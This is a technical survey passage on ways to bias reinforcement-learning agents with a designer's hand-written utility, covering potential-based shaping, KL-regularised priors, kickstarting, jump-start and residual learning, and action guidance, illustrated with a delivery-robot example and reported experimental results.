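Potential-based shaping gives outcome safety only in that it leaves the best policy unchanged. A real learner stops after a limited number of steps and may never find that policy. Shaping has the same effect as changing the starting Q-values, and Wiewiora warns that a potential that sets them too low can greatly slow exploration.

Müller and Kudenko demonstrated this by giving a Q-learning agent the best possible potential Φ, the optimal state values, on a 25 × 25 grid. The agent converged quickly when its Q-values started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they all started at 1 or all started at −1. Optimal actions have a shaped reward of 0 here, so starting at 1 makes every untried action look better than an optimal one. Starting at −1 makes the first mediocre action look good, so the agent keeps repeating it.

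They showed that when all Q-values start at Q₀, the first attempt at an action raises its Q-value only if R + F is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. An effective potential should satisfy this condition for steps in the right direction and no others.

A natural potential, Φ = −(distance to the destination), can fail this test. With γ = 0.9, Q₀ = 0 and the robot 10 steps away, a step closer earns 0.9 × (−9) + 10 = 1.9, standing still earns 1.0, and a step in the wrong direction earns 0.1. All three are positive, so whichever action the robot tries first looks better than the untried ones.

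Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add the same constant to the potential of every state that doesn't end the episode. This preserves the designer's preferences between these states and shifts every shaping reward between them by a fixed amount b. In the example, adding 10 to the potentials gives b = −1 and changes the three rewards to 0.9, 0 and −0.9. But the destination's potential has to stay at zero, so the last step of the trip now earns 1 − 9 = −8. The best policy is still to finish, but early in training this negative reward discourages the robot from doing so.

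In the experiments, the shift helped on a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, where only the value of b that matched the starting Q-values led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The drawback appeared when every step instead had a reward of −1. The matching b then worked in only some of the five runs. The shift had made every way of ending an episode look attractive, and some agents kept returning to where the time limit had once cut them off.

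Müller and Kudenko also tested the method with DQN, which estimates Q-values with a neural network. In Cart Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the potential rewarded a small pole angle. The agents learned faster than without shaping when b was zero or negative, but almost never succeeded when b was positive. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the potential was the car's speed, and a b of 1 worked best, as the theory predicted. These benchmarks are small, but the potentials were hand-written and incomplete, as a designer's U usually is.

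### Advice about actions

A potential that depends only on the state cannot encode a preference for one action over another, such as taking a shortcut. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method to potentials that depend on both state and action. In look-ahead advice, the extra reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. This lowers each Q-value by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action.

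For example, suppose Φ(s, a) is the robot's original U, which is 1 for the shortcut and 0 for the corridor, and each trip is one decision. At the start all Q-values are 0, so adding Φ makes the robot prefer the shortcut. After training on the shaped reward, the Q-values are 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for the shortcut and 1.0 for the corridor. Adding Φ back restores 0.8 and 1.0, and the robot takes the corridor. Omitting this correction would bias the robot against the action with the higher U.

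Look-back advice compares the current state and action with the previous ones, s₋ and a₋, using Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ. It doesn't need the next action. According to Harutyunyan and colleagues, the 2003 work gave a theoretical framework only for the look-ahead version.

Both versions can lose information. If the designer gives two successive state-action pairs a potential of 1 to encourage both, the shaping reward between them is γ − 1, which is close to zero. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted the designer to specify the extra reward U(s, a) directly and still keep the guarantee. In their method, dynamic potential-based advice, the learner trains a second value function Φ on −U while it learns the task, and uses the changing estimates of Φ as potentials. Once Φ has converged, it satisfies

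Φ(s, a) = −U(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)],

where E denotes the expected value. The average shaping reward, γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a), is then exactly U(s, a). They claimed that the best policy would stay the same if Φ started at zero. On their grid, the method learned faster than a learner without advice and avoided the trap that had caught the learner with the plain bonus.

*Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping* (Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to an existing policy, rewarding the learner for choosing the action that the old policy would have chosen. This is close to using a utility policy, although the old policy came from reinforcement learning rather than a hand-written utility. In a three-dimensional version of Mountain Car, a policy trained for only 25 episodes on the ordinary version still sped up learning. The speed-up was shown by experiment, but the promise that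 a bad old policy would do no lasting damage depended on the claim about Φ.

That claim was wrong. Once the average shaping reward equals U, the learner is training on R + U, the same sum that caused the loops. Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the proof. The shaping rewards collected from time t onwards leave a shift of −Φ(s, a), where Φ takes its value at time t, but the proof used its value at the start of training. Starting Φ at zero therefore doesn't remove the shift.

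They confirmed this on a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The learner did not converge to the best policy, even with more exploration. Adding the current Φ back whenever the learner chose an action fixed this problem. But with good advice, the corrected method learned more slowly than a learner without advice. This happened because the values of Φ for recommended actions kept falling during early training, so the correction, which used the latest Φ, subtracted more than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

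### Keeping the advice out of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues replaced the method with policy-invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The learner estimates its Q-values from R alone and learns a separate value function, Φ, from the advice. It combines them only when it chooses an action, by picking the one with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a).

Φ is the expected long-run total of the advice rewards, without the minus sign of the earlier method. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to 0 over C episodes. After that, the learner acts on Q alone. Q converges to the correct values under the usual conditions, which include trying every action in every state repeatedly.

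In the robot example, PIES favours the shortcut until ξ drops below 0.2, the true gap between the two routes. If ξ falls to zero over 100 trips, the robot switches to the corridor after about 80 trips, provided it has explored enough to know both values. The final policy is right, but the expected number of accidents before the switch is about 0.8.

PIES found the best policy on the four-square grid even with advice that pointed away from the goal. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised learner on the larger grid, Cart Pole and Mountain Car. Behboudian and colleagues reported results with bad advice only for the four-square grid, so the evidence for robustness to bad advice on harder tasks is mostly theoretical. They also chose C from several candidates by performance. The best value on the four-square grid was 5 with bad advice and 50 with good advice, but a designer doesn't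 know in advance which kind they have written. Choosing a schedule for reducing such a weight is a separate problem.

Earlier experiments by Knox and Stone support keeping advice out of the reward. They compared several ways of combining human feedback with a task reward, and Behboudian and colleagues report that biasing the choice of action was among the most successful. With this method, the learner's estimates reflect only the task, so they need no correction when the advice ends.

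### A guessed value function and a shorter horizon

Potential-based shaping leaves the learner with the same long-range problem, even if the designer has a good idea of how valuable each state is. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use that idea to shorten the problem. The designer supplies a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at the best return available from each state, and a number λ between 0 and 1. The learner then trains with a modified reward and a smaller discount factor:

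r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)], and γ̃ = λγ.

Setting λ = 1 gives the original task. With λ = 0, the learner looks only one step ahead and relies on h for everything later. With values in between, the learner looks further ahead but still relies partly on h for later rewards. If γ is 0.99, rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, and λ = 0.95 reduces this to about 17.

Like the plain bonus, this modified reward gives the robot something for entering good states, but the lower discount factor limits how much those rewards can add up to. With h = 1/3 in the zone and λ = 0.5, each entry adds a reward of 0.15 and the discount factor is 0.45, so looping is worth 0.19 and finishing 0.60. An inaccurate h can still mislead the robot. For example, if the robot can wait inside the zone, where h is 1.2 but the true value is 1, then with λ = 0 waiting appears worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.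 Finishing is worth only 1, so the robot waits. Finishing becomes the better choice again once λ exceeds about 0.44.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the gap between the learner's return and the best possible return equals regret plus bias. Regret measures how far the learner falls short of the best policy for the modified task, and a short horizon makes it easier to reduce. Bias measures the loss from solving the modified task instead of the original. It is zero when λ = 1 or when h is the true optimal value function. A small λ therefore suits a learner with little experience and a good heuristic, and λ should rise as the learner gains experience.

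The bias also depends on the kind of error in h. Adding a constant to h in every state has no effect. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if, in every state, looking one step ahead with the best action gives a value at least as high as h itself. The guess of 1.2 fails this test, since the best action in the zone gives only 1.08. For an improvable heuristic,

bias ≤ (1 − λ)γE[Σ (λγ)ᵗ⁻¹(V*(sₜ) − h(sₜ))],

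where V* is the true optimal value, the sum runs over t = 1, 2, …, and the states are those that an optimal policy visits. Underestimating a state that the best policy never visits adds nothing to this bound. Overestimates are more dangerous, because they can attract the learner to places with nothing to offer.

A designer who has a utility policy can get an improvable heuristic by setting h to the policy's expected return under R from each state. No policy has a higher expected return than the best one, so this h never overestimates the optimal value. In practice, the designer has to estimate the returns from trial runs, and the guarantee holds only as far as those estimates are accurate.

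Even a poor policy can provide a useful h. In a ten-state chain, Cheng and colleagues used the values of a random policy as h, and the learner found the best policy with λ at 0.5 or less. The values of a short-sighted policy misled the learner at λ = 0.5, even though that policy earned more from the starting state than the random one. The random policy's values worked better because they rose along the chain in the same direction as the true values.

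Their test closest to a hand-written utility used a simulated robot arm that received a reward of −1 per step until it reached a target. The heuristic was the current reward minus 100 times the distance from the arm's tip to the target. SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control, performed poorly both on the original reward and with potential-based shaping, while the heuristic-guided version reached the best performance much faster. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the scale of the rewards, which potential-based shaping changes and to which SAC is sensitive.

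In four other control tasks, they fitted h to data from earlier policies. Learning generally sped up, but the gain was small in one task, and in another the learner may have settled on a worse solution. They tuned the schedule for λ separately for each task and heuristic. On a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule kept λ at about 0.95 for almost all of training, so the heuristic still influenced the learner at the end.

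## Using the utility policy as a prior over actions

The softened utility policy gives every action a probability. A designer can use these probabilities as a prior, π₀, and penalise the learner for departing from them. The learner then follows the utility policy by default and departs from it only where the extra task reward outweighs the penalty.

### The one-step solution

Take a task that consists of a single decision. The KL divergence measures how far the learner's policy π departs from the prior:

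KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The learner maximises its expected reward minus α times this divergence,

Σ π(a)R(a) − α KL(π‖π₀),

so α is the bias strength. To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(R(a)/α) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for R(a) and substituting the result into the objective gives

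α log Z − α KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*. We therefore get the best policy by multiplying each prior probability by exp(R(a)/α) and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

If the prior is a utility policy with π₀(a) ∝ exp(βU(a)), this becomes

π(a) ∝ exp(βU(a) + R(a)/α) = exp((R(a) + αβU(a))/α).

In a single decision, the utility prior gives the same policy as a uniform prior with a bonus of αβU added to the reward R. The bonus shrinks as α falls.

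### When the reward overrides the utility

With β = 2, the delivery robot's prior gives the shortcut a probability of 79% and splits the rest equally between the corridor and waiting. The table shows what the robot does once it has learned R.

| α | Bonus for the shortcut | Shortcut | Corridor | Waiting | Shortcut with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 82% | 13% | 5% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% | 50% | almost 0 | 12% |
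| 0.05 | 0.1 | 12% | 88% | almost 0 | 2% |

At α = 1, the robot takes the shortcut slightly more often than it would under the prior alone, because R mainly moves probability away from waiting. The last column shows that the robot would sometimes take the shortcut even without any utility, since a positive α always leaves some randomness in its choices.

The corridor and the shortcut are equally likely when the corridor's advantage in reward, ΔR, balances the shortcut's advantage in utility, ΔU. This happens when ΔR/α = βΔU, or

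α = ΔR/(βΔU) = 0.2/(2 × 1) = 0.1.

Below this value, what the robot has learned about R outweighs the wrong utility. For a prior that doesn't come from a softened utility, the log ratio of the two prior probabilities replaces βΔU.

The designer doesn't know ΔR in advance, and a small true difference between two actions requires a small α. The robot takes the shortcut on fewer than 1% of trips only if α is below about 0.03, which is lower than the crossover value. The condition doesn't depend on the number of trips, so with α fixed at 0.1, the robot still takes the shortcut half the time after a million trips. This is why designers usually lower α during training.

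The condition also concerns only R, so it offers no protection against mistakes that R shares with U.

### Tasks with many steps

In a longer task, the learner pays the penalty in every state it visits. The penalty splits into two parts: an expected bonus of α log π₀(a|s) for the action taken, and a reward for keeping the learner's own choices varied. For a utility policy, the bonus is

α log π₀(a|s) = αβU(s, a) − α log Σ exp(βU(s, b)),

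where the sum runs over all actions b available in state s. In a single decision, the sum is the same for every action and has no effect. Over many steps, the learner's actions determine which states it reaches, so the sum matters.

Because of this term, adding 10 to the utility of every action in a state doesn't change the prior. The prior can encode a preference between actions in the same state, but not that one state is better than another. If U scores states, the designer first has to convert those scores into preferences between actions.

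The full penalty also prevents the profitable loops of the previous section. Since the KL divergence is never negative, a policy's penalised return can't exceed its return under R. A robot can't gain reward by looping around the destination, although a large α may keep it looping if the prior favours that.

Using only the bonus α log π₀(a|s) is less safe. The bonus is −0.24α for an action to which the prior gives 79% probability, but −1.10α for every action in a state where the prior gives three actions equal probability. The learner therefore gains from visiting states where the prior puts most of its probability on one action, and from ending the episode early.

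Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, derived the many-step solution, which has the same form as before:

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α).

Here Q includes the penalties the learner expects to incur later. G-learning estimates Q from experience and provably converges for any fixed α. It was designed to correct Q-learning's tendency to be too optimistic, which comes from taking the highest of several noisy estimates. With a large α, G-learning instead averages the estimates, weighted by the prior.

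Fox and colleagues point out that a prior can express that moving into a wall is usually, but not always, a bad idea, whereas deleting the action would rule it out completely. They also warn that an incorrect prior can hinder learning, and advise designers to put all their knowledge into the prior and nothing more. Their examples used a uniform prior, so the results support committing gradually to the best-looking action but don't test a hand-written utility.

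### Priors that are too confident

An action with a prior probability of zero keeps that probability however much reward it would bring, because the solution multiplies the prior by a term that depends on reward. A planner that always returns a single best action gives every other action a prior of zero. The designer can avoid this by mixing the planner's output with random choice. If the planner's choice counts for 90% and a uniform choice for 10%, the shortcut gets 93% and the corridor 3.3%. The ratio is 28, which puts the crossover at α = 0.2/log 28, or about 0.06.

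A very high β has nearly the same effect as giving an action zero probability. With β = 10, a robot following the prior takes the corridor about once in 22,000 trips. If it chose its training actions this way, it would hardly ever find out what taking the corridor earns, which the crossover condition assumes it knows. Arbitrary values of U in situations the designer never considered, like the lava in the earlier example, can also accidentally push an action's probability this close to zero.

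For continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, designers often use a normal distribution as the prior. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, analysed the effect of making its variance σ₀² too small. The penalty pulls an action a towards the prior's mean μ₀ with strength α(a − μ₀)/σ₀². For an action 0.1 away from the mean, this is 10α at a variance of 0.01 and 100α at 0.001. As the variance approaches zero, the pull grows without limit and outweighs the reward.

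Experiments on simulated walking tasks tested this with a prior whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best performance. The mean actions stayed fixed while the variance was set to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. At smaller variances, the penalty and the learner's updates exploded, and performance stalled or collapsed. Even smaller variances could not be tested because the numbers overflowed.

A prior can easily become overconfident when a neural network learns it from demonstrations. Rudner and colleagues found that the network's variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero elsewhere, so the prior was most confident where it had no data. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 didn't solve the problem. It limits how strongly the prior pulls the learner, but the prior still favours poor actions in unfamiliar states.

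Their remedy was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. They compared it with neural-network methods for estimating uncertainty on a task in which a simulated hand opens a door. Every method used the same mean actions, which by themselves succeeded about 80% of the time. The learner reached nearly 100% with the Gaussian process's variances, but with the networks' variances it reached at most 20% and then got worse. The Gaussian process is slower to run. On one walking task with 15,000 data points, it increased the time for a round of training from 12 seconds to 47, but with 1,000 points a round took only 16 seconds.

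If a designer uses a single β everywhere, the prior is no less confident in states the designer never considered than in those the designer did. This mistake is similar to the collapse in uncertainty that can occur when a prior is learned from demonstrations, even though a hand-written utility uses none. The results suggest lowering β in states unlike those in which the designer tested U.

### Kickstarting

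Kickstarting uses a teacher's action probabilities in a slightly different way. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose all the actions and asked the teacher what it would have done in each state. They then added a penalty to the learner's training objective:

−λ Σ π_T(a|s) log π(a|s),

where π_T is the teacher's policy and λ is the bias strength. Apart from a constant, this is λ times KL(π_T‖π), with the two policies in the opposite order from before.

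The order matters for actions the teacher never takes. Suppose the robot's teacher always takes the shortcut. Under the earlier penalty, the robot could never take the corridor. Under the kickstarting penalty, the best policy takes the shortcut with probability λ/0.2, or always if λ is 0.2 or more. With λ = 0.1, the robot takes the corridor half the time. A designer can therefore use a planner as a kickstarting teacher without first softening its choices, but the robot can't stop taking the shortcut entirely while λ is positive.

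Schmitt and colleagues tested the method on 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, with human performance scored as 100. A small network that had scored 39.7 taught a larger one. With a constant λ of 1, the larger network scored 40.0 after a billion frames but only 41.2 after 10 billion. Without a teacher, it reached 51.9. The constant bias helped early on but lowered the final score. When λ was tuned automatically, λ became almost negligible after about two billion frames, and the final score was 56.9.

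The teachers were previously trained networks, so these scores don't show how much a utility policy would help. The plateau can occur with any teacher, because a constant penalty term penalizes disagreement with the teacher however much the learner has improved.

Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, later found a theoretical flaw in the kickstarting update. It makes the learner agree with the teacher in the states it currently visits, but doesn't account for how changing the policy changes those states. They proved that these updates don't follow the gradient of any single objective. Without a task reward, a learner that stores its policy in a table still converges to the teacher, but adding a reward can make training cycle forever.

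In Czarnecki and colleagues' example of such a cycle, the teacher can tell apart two states that look identical to the learner. A utility policy may well have this advantage, for instance if it plans with a map while the robot sees only its camera image. They fixed the problem by subtracting the next step's penalty from the reward, so that the learner accounts for future disagreement. The KL-penalised objective in this section already accounts for it. They also note that researchers often force training to settle by shrinking the updates or stopping early, which can hide the flaw.

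### A different strength in each state

A utility is often good in most states and wrong in a few. Centa and Preux tested how much harm bad advice in a few states can do. They generated 1,000 grid worlds, trained a teacher in each, and replaced its advice in a handful of states with a policy that preferred the actions with the lowest Q-values. They picked states the learner was likely to visit, usually close to the best route. This resembles a misspecified utility more closely than random noise does, because the advice in those states is wrong every time.

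Three such states were enough to make existing methods learn more slowly than a learner with no prior. For comparison, the teachers had visited roughly 130 different states in training, and their routes were about 10 steps long.

Centa and Preux's remedy gives each state a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies the log π₀ bonus. The algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the critic's errors in predicting the rewards. When three states were bad, learners with adjustable weights still beat the learner without a prior. The average weight started at about 0.5 and fell to 0.30 in bad states and 0.43 in the others. The difference is modest, partly because the weights hardly change in states the learner rarely visits.

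Centa and Preux also tried five simulated walking and running tasks, with the best policies from earlier training runs as teachers. A learner that received only the log π₀ bonus did no better than random. They think the bonus is too noisy when there are many possible actions. A version that averages the bonus over the learner's actions worked better but made no progress on two tasks. The version with adjustable weights beat ordinary training on four of the five, but it needed different settings for different tasks, and the setting affected how far it departed from the fixed version.

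The weights respond only to rewards and the critic's predictions, so they can't reflect harm that R omits.

### What a Bayesian prior does differently

A Bayesian prior loses influence as evidence accumulates, without any schedule. In the work of Syed and Schapire, the evidence consists of a mentor's actions. Their learner looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ K(s, a) log π(a|s) + wV(π),

where K(s, a) counts how often the mentor took action a in state s, V(π) is the value of the policy in a rough, hand-specified model of the task, and w is the weight of the prior. The counts grow with every demonstration while w stays the same.

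Suppose w is 20, V is the expected U of one trip, and the robot watches a mentor who always takes the corridor. After n trips, the most probable policy takes the shortcut with probability 1 − n/20, which is 50% after 10 trips and zero after 20. The KL-penalised robot with α = 0.1 would stay at 50% forever.

Their experiments closely match the case of a utility with a missing term. In mazes of 30 × 30 squares, the mentor avoided obstacles that covered 15% of the squares, but the hand-specified model included only the goal, so its best policy went straight through the obstacles. The prior still helped the learner estimate the mentor's policy over a thousandfold range of w. It also remained useful in a test with weaker mentors, when the mentor's policy had about 80% of the best possible value.

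Syed and Schapire also compared this prior with one that favoured a particular policy in every state. For some weights, that alternative was more accurate with few demonstrations but became a handicap with more. Every action in these mazes had an exact duplicate, so many policies were equally good and preferring one was partly arbitrary. A designer who uses a single utility policy as the prior runs the same risk.

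All these results measure how closely the learner matched the mentor, not how much reward it earned. The method treats the mentor as correct. It also requires a mentor, whereas the KL-penalised learner needs only R.

Another Bayesian approach places the prior on possible environments. In *Informed Posterior Sampling*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023) update this prior using an expert's demonstrations. They assume that the expert chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βq), where q is each action's true long-run value. The learner then repeatedly samples an environment, follows the best policy for it and updates the environments' probabilities again.

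The learner's regret, here the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, has a proven bound. If ε is the probability that the first sampled policy is not the best one, the bound grows roughly with √(εT) over T steps, apart from a constant. Good demonstrations make ε small. But the bound averages over environments drawn from the prior, so it guarantees nothing if the designer's prior is wrong.

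Experiments tested a practical approximation of the method with experts that violated its assumptions. Some experts had errors in their values, some had a β that varied between states, some chose random actions 20% of the time, and a mixture combined several flawed experts. Across four kinds of flawed expert and one mixture, each tested in three environments, the method had lower average regret than the same method without demonstrations in all 15 cases. It also beat a version that treated the demonstrations as ordinary experience.

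In a further test, on a chain of 50 states with the large reward at the far end, steps selected at random from the combined demonstrations of three flawed experts did not help. The regret was about 38,500, the same as without demonstrations. Using a continuous stretch from each of the same experts reduced it to about 5,100. In another test on this chain, with only 100 steps from a well-modelled expert, the regret was about 42,800, higher than without demonstrations.

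Tang and colleagues gave their flawed experts independent random errors for each action, but a misspecified utility can be wrong in the same direction everywhere. Their learner also treats the expert's choices as evidence about the world. A utility policy's choices reflect only what the designer already believed, so presenting them as demonstrations would make the learner count the designer's beliefs as observations.

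## Letting the utility policy act during training

A utility policy can also choose some of the actions during training. The learner then experiences good outcomes long before it could reach them alone. It also experiences the effects of the designer's mistakes, because a utility policy that prefers the shortcut sends the robot down it. The methods in this section differ in when the utility policy acts and in whether the finished agent still needs it.

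### Acting with some probability

In the simplest method, the utility policy acts with probability p at each step, and the learner acts otherwise. A learner that estimates Q-values can train on both kinds of step, because the reward for an action normally doesn't depend on which policy chose it.

Suppose the utility policy always turns correctly in the earlier task of making 20 correct turns in a row, while the untrained learner turns at random. With p = 0.9, each turn is correct 95% of the time, and the robot completes the sequence on 36% of its attempts. With p = 0.5, the completion rate drops to 0.3%. Even a small share of random turns makes most long sequences fail, so the utility policy needs to act on nearly every step early in training.

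The designer can lower p on a schedule or let an algorithm learn it. Once p reaches zero, the learner acts alone and the deployed agent no longer needs the utility policy. If p stays above zero, the learner gets less practice in the states that its own mistakes lead to.

### Jump-starting each episode

Copying the utility policy into the learner and continuing training from there can fail. In *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies*, Uchendu and Xiao (2022) trained a policy to walk a simulated four-legged robot through a maze, then continued training it with a new, untrained critic. Performance dropped at once and did not recover, because updates based on the critic's meaningless estimates overwrote the good policy.

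Jump-starting avoids this by keeping the two policies separate. The guide-policy controls the first h steps of each episode and the learner controls the rest. At first h covers almost the whole episode. Each time the combined policy's performance reaches a chosen threshold, h gets smaller, until the learner controls every step and the deployed agent doesn't need the guide.

In the 20-turn task, the guide makes the first 19 turns and leaves the last one to the robot, which at first gets it right half the time. Once the robot has learned that turn, the guide stops after 18, so the robot again has only one new turn to learn. The robot needs dozens of attempts instead of about a million.

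The polynomial guarantee in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* requires that, at every step of the episode, the best policy visits each state at most C times as often as the guide does. For a small enough task, the bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best one is proportional to C/√T after T samples, so doubling C quadruples the samples needed for the same bound. If a utility policy always takes the shortcut, it never visits the far end of the corridor, so C is infinite and there is no guarantee. A softened utility policy keeps C finite, although C may still be very large.

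The experiments used guides learned from data. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to pick a particular object from a table. A guide trained on 20 demonstrations succeeded 5% of the time. The jump-started learner reached 54%, compared with 29% for the same learning algorithm without a guide but with the demonstrations in its replay buffer. The gradual handover mattered less than the guide itself. When the guide instead acted for a random number of steps in each episode, the final success rate was 53%, though learning was slower at first.

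Jump-starting did not always help. In a task where a simulated hand had to open a door, jump-starting lowered the average score from 50 to 29 when the learner had already trained on the full data set.

One experiment comes close to testing a misspecified utility. The guide had learned to lift any object, but the learner had to lift a particular one. The learner did worse than with a guide trained for the right task, but better than with no guide. The guide helped despite its wrong objective because it still brought the arm to the objects.

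A guide that avoids the relevant states is worse than no guide. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a guide that stands still in a maze and holds the learner back until the handover is complete. A utility that favours waiting would produce such a guide. The guide might also prevent the handover, because h shrinks only when performance reaches the threshold.

### Letting the critic choose

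The designer can avoid setting a schedule by letting the learner's critic decide which policy acts. Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a policy on human demonstrations. At each step, this policy and the learner both propose an action, and the agent takes the one with the higher estimated Q-value. The same choice enters the critic's training target,

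r + γ max(Q(s′, a_U), Q(s′, a_L)),

where a_U is the action proposed by the fixed policy in the next state and a_L is the learner's proposal. The target assumes that the agent will keep choosing between the two policies, so the deployed agent needs both. If the designer removed the fixed policy, the Q-values would describe an agent that no longer exists.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated and three real robot tasks, and it matched or beat the alternatives on all of them. On a real cloth-hanging task, it performed 2.4 times as well as the next best reinforcement learning method. These results involve imitated human behaviour, which a utility policy may not resemble.

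The critic's choice can become permanent too early. Suppose the robot has learned that the shortcut is worth 0.8, but its estimate for the corridor is still the initial 0. When the learner proposes the corridor, the robot compares 0 with 0.8 and takes the shortcut, so it never finds out that the corridor is worth 1.0. Hu and colleagues describe this problem for learners that store Q-values in a table. They suspect it matters less for large networks that process images, where updating one estimate also changes many others.

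They fix this by choosing between the two proposals with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ). With β = 5, the robot takes a proposed corridor about 2% of the time at first, and 73% of the time after it has learned the corridor's true value. This soft version worked better in their experiments on tasks with compact, non-image inputs.

### Correcting a base action

When actions are numbers, such as motor speeds, the learner can adjust the utility policy's action instead of replacing it. In residual learning, the executed action is

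a = π_U(s) + f(s),

where π_U is the fixed policy and f is the correction that the learner trains. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) used this sum to combine a hand-engineered controller with a learned policy. The learner doesn't need to know how the fixed policy works, so π_U can be a planner or any other program. But the deployed agent always needs π_U, because f alone is only a correction.

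Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, took two precautions to keep the learner from damaging a good controller. They initialized the last layer of the learner's network to zero, so the agent initially behaves exactly like the controller. They also trained the critic alone until its error fell below a threshold, which avoids the collapse that Uchendu and Xiao observed.

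In one task, a simulated robot had to push a block to a target. The hand-designed controller had the right goal but assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0. The actual coefficient was 0.18, so the controller pushed the block off the table. After a million steps, the residual learner had corrected this error, while a learner without the controller had not even learned to touch the block.

Many designers also limit the size of f. *Res-HIL* (2026) cites Policy Decorator, a method that combines bounded corrections with gradually increasing exploration. A bound keeps the agent close to behaviour the designer has tested, but can also prevent it from correcting a large mistake. If the utility policy drives at 2.0 metres per second and the bound is 0.5, the robot can never go slower than 1.5, even if the best speed is 1.2. Residual learning can't correct a choice of route at all, since there is no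 route halfway between the corridor and the shortcut.

Some designers use a controller partly to reduce dangerous exploration. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019), a simple controller moved a robot's gripper towards its goal at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. It covered the five-centimetre distance in about ten steps, and the learner corrected the movement. However, a controller's guarantees don't automatically hold once a learner modifies it. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) points out that letting the learner change the controller's own parameters weakens any safety guarantee the controller had. Another approach tries to preserve the guarantee by allowing only linear corrections, which greatly limits how good the final policy can be.

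### Guides that apply only in some states

A designer may trust U only in the corridors where it was tested. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (Daoudi, Robu and colleagues, 2023) lets the designer supply a guide and, for each state, a confidence in it between 0 and 1.

The strictest way to use this confidence is to let the guide act wherever the confidence exceeds a cutoff. This gives the learner a good start and keeps the guide's protection against dangerous states, but the learner can never improve on a bad guide in the states where the guide acts. According to Daoudi and colleagues, methods that put the guide into the reward or the policy update can overcome a bad guide, but they provide neither a good start nor protection. Their method starts from the guide's action and learns a perturbation that moves it towards better actions. They report that it improved learning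 in all their test environments, especially early on.

A confidence function can limit U's effect in states the designer never considered, such as the lava. But the designer has to recognise those states in advance, and a designer who is confident in the shortcut will give it a confidence of 1.

### Training separate policies on U and R

The methods so far use an existing utility policy. The designer can also train one alongside the learner, as a second policy with U as its reward. Of the tested methods, this is the closest to biasing a learner with a hand-written utility, because the second policy's reward is a hand-written utility.

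Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, tested this in a simplified real-time strategy game. A main agent learned only from the task reward, and an auxiliary agent learned from a hand-written reward. Both trained on the same games. For the first part of training, the auxiliary agent had a 0.95 probability of choosing the action at each step. In the standard versions, this probability then fell steadily to zero, so the final main agent did not need the auxiliary one.

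The learners adjusted action probabilities directly, so they had to correct for actions the other agent chose. If the main agent would have chosen an action half as often as the auxiliary agent did, that action's result counts half as much in the main agent's update. These factors multiply over a whole game and can become extreme, so Huang and Ontañón limited them. Early runs sometimes failed, which they attributed to too many games in which the main agent earned no task reward, so they skipped updates from those games.

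In the hardest of three tasks, the agent had to defeat a mostly random opponent. R was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The hand-written reward gave 5 for a win, 7 for each combat unit built and smaller amounts for gathering resources, attacking and approaching the enemy base. Building one combat unit therefore earned more than winning, and a longer game gave the agent time to build more.

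In the game that Huang and Ontañón show, an agent trained directly on this reward built workers and soldiers but still had not won after 6,000 time steps. The main agent trained with action guidance was about to win after 440. Across the three tasks, agents trained with action guidance learned almost as fast as agents trained on the hand-written reward. Although U was badly misspecified, the auxiliary agent still learned from it to do things that made winning possible. Both agents start untrained and act at random at first, which a designer can avoid by building the utility policy beforehand.

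*Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) extended the idea to several hand-written rewards. Each reward trains its own policy, another policy trains on R, and all of them share their experience. A controller, also trained on R, chooses which policy acts at each step. If all the hand-written rewards are useless, the controller can choose the policy trained on R. Yang and colleagues show that the method still converges to the best policy when the underlying algorithm is tabular Q-learning.

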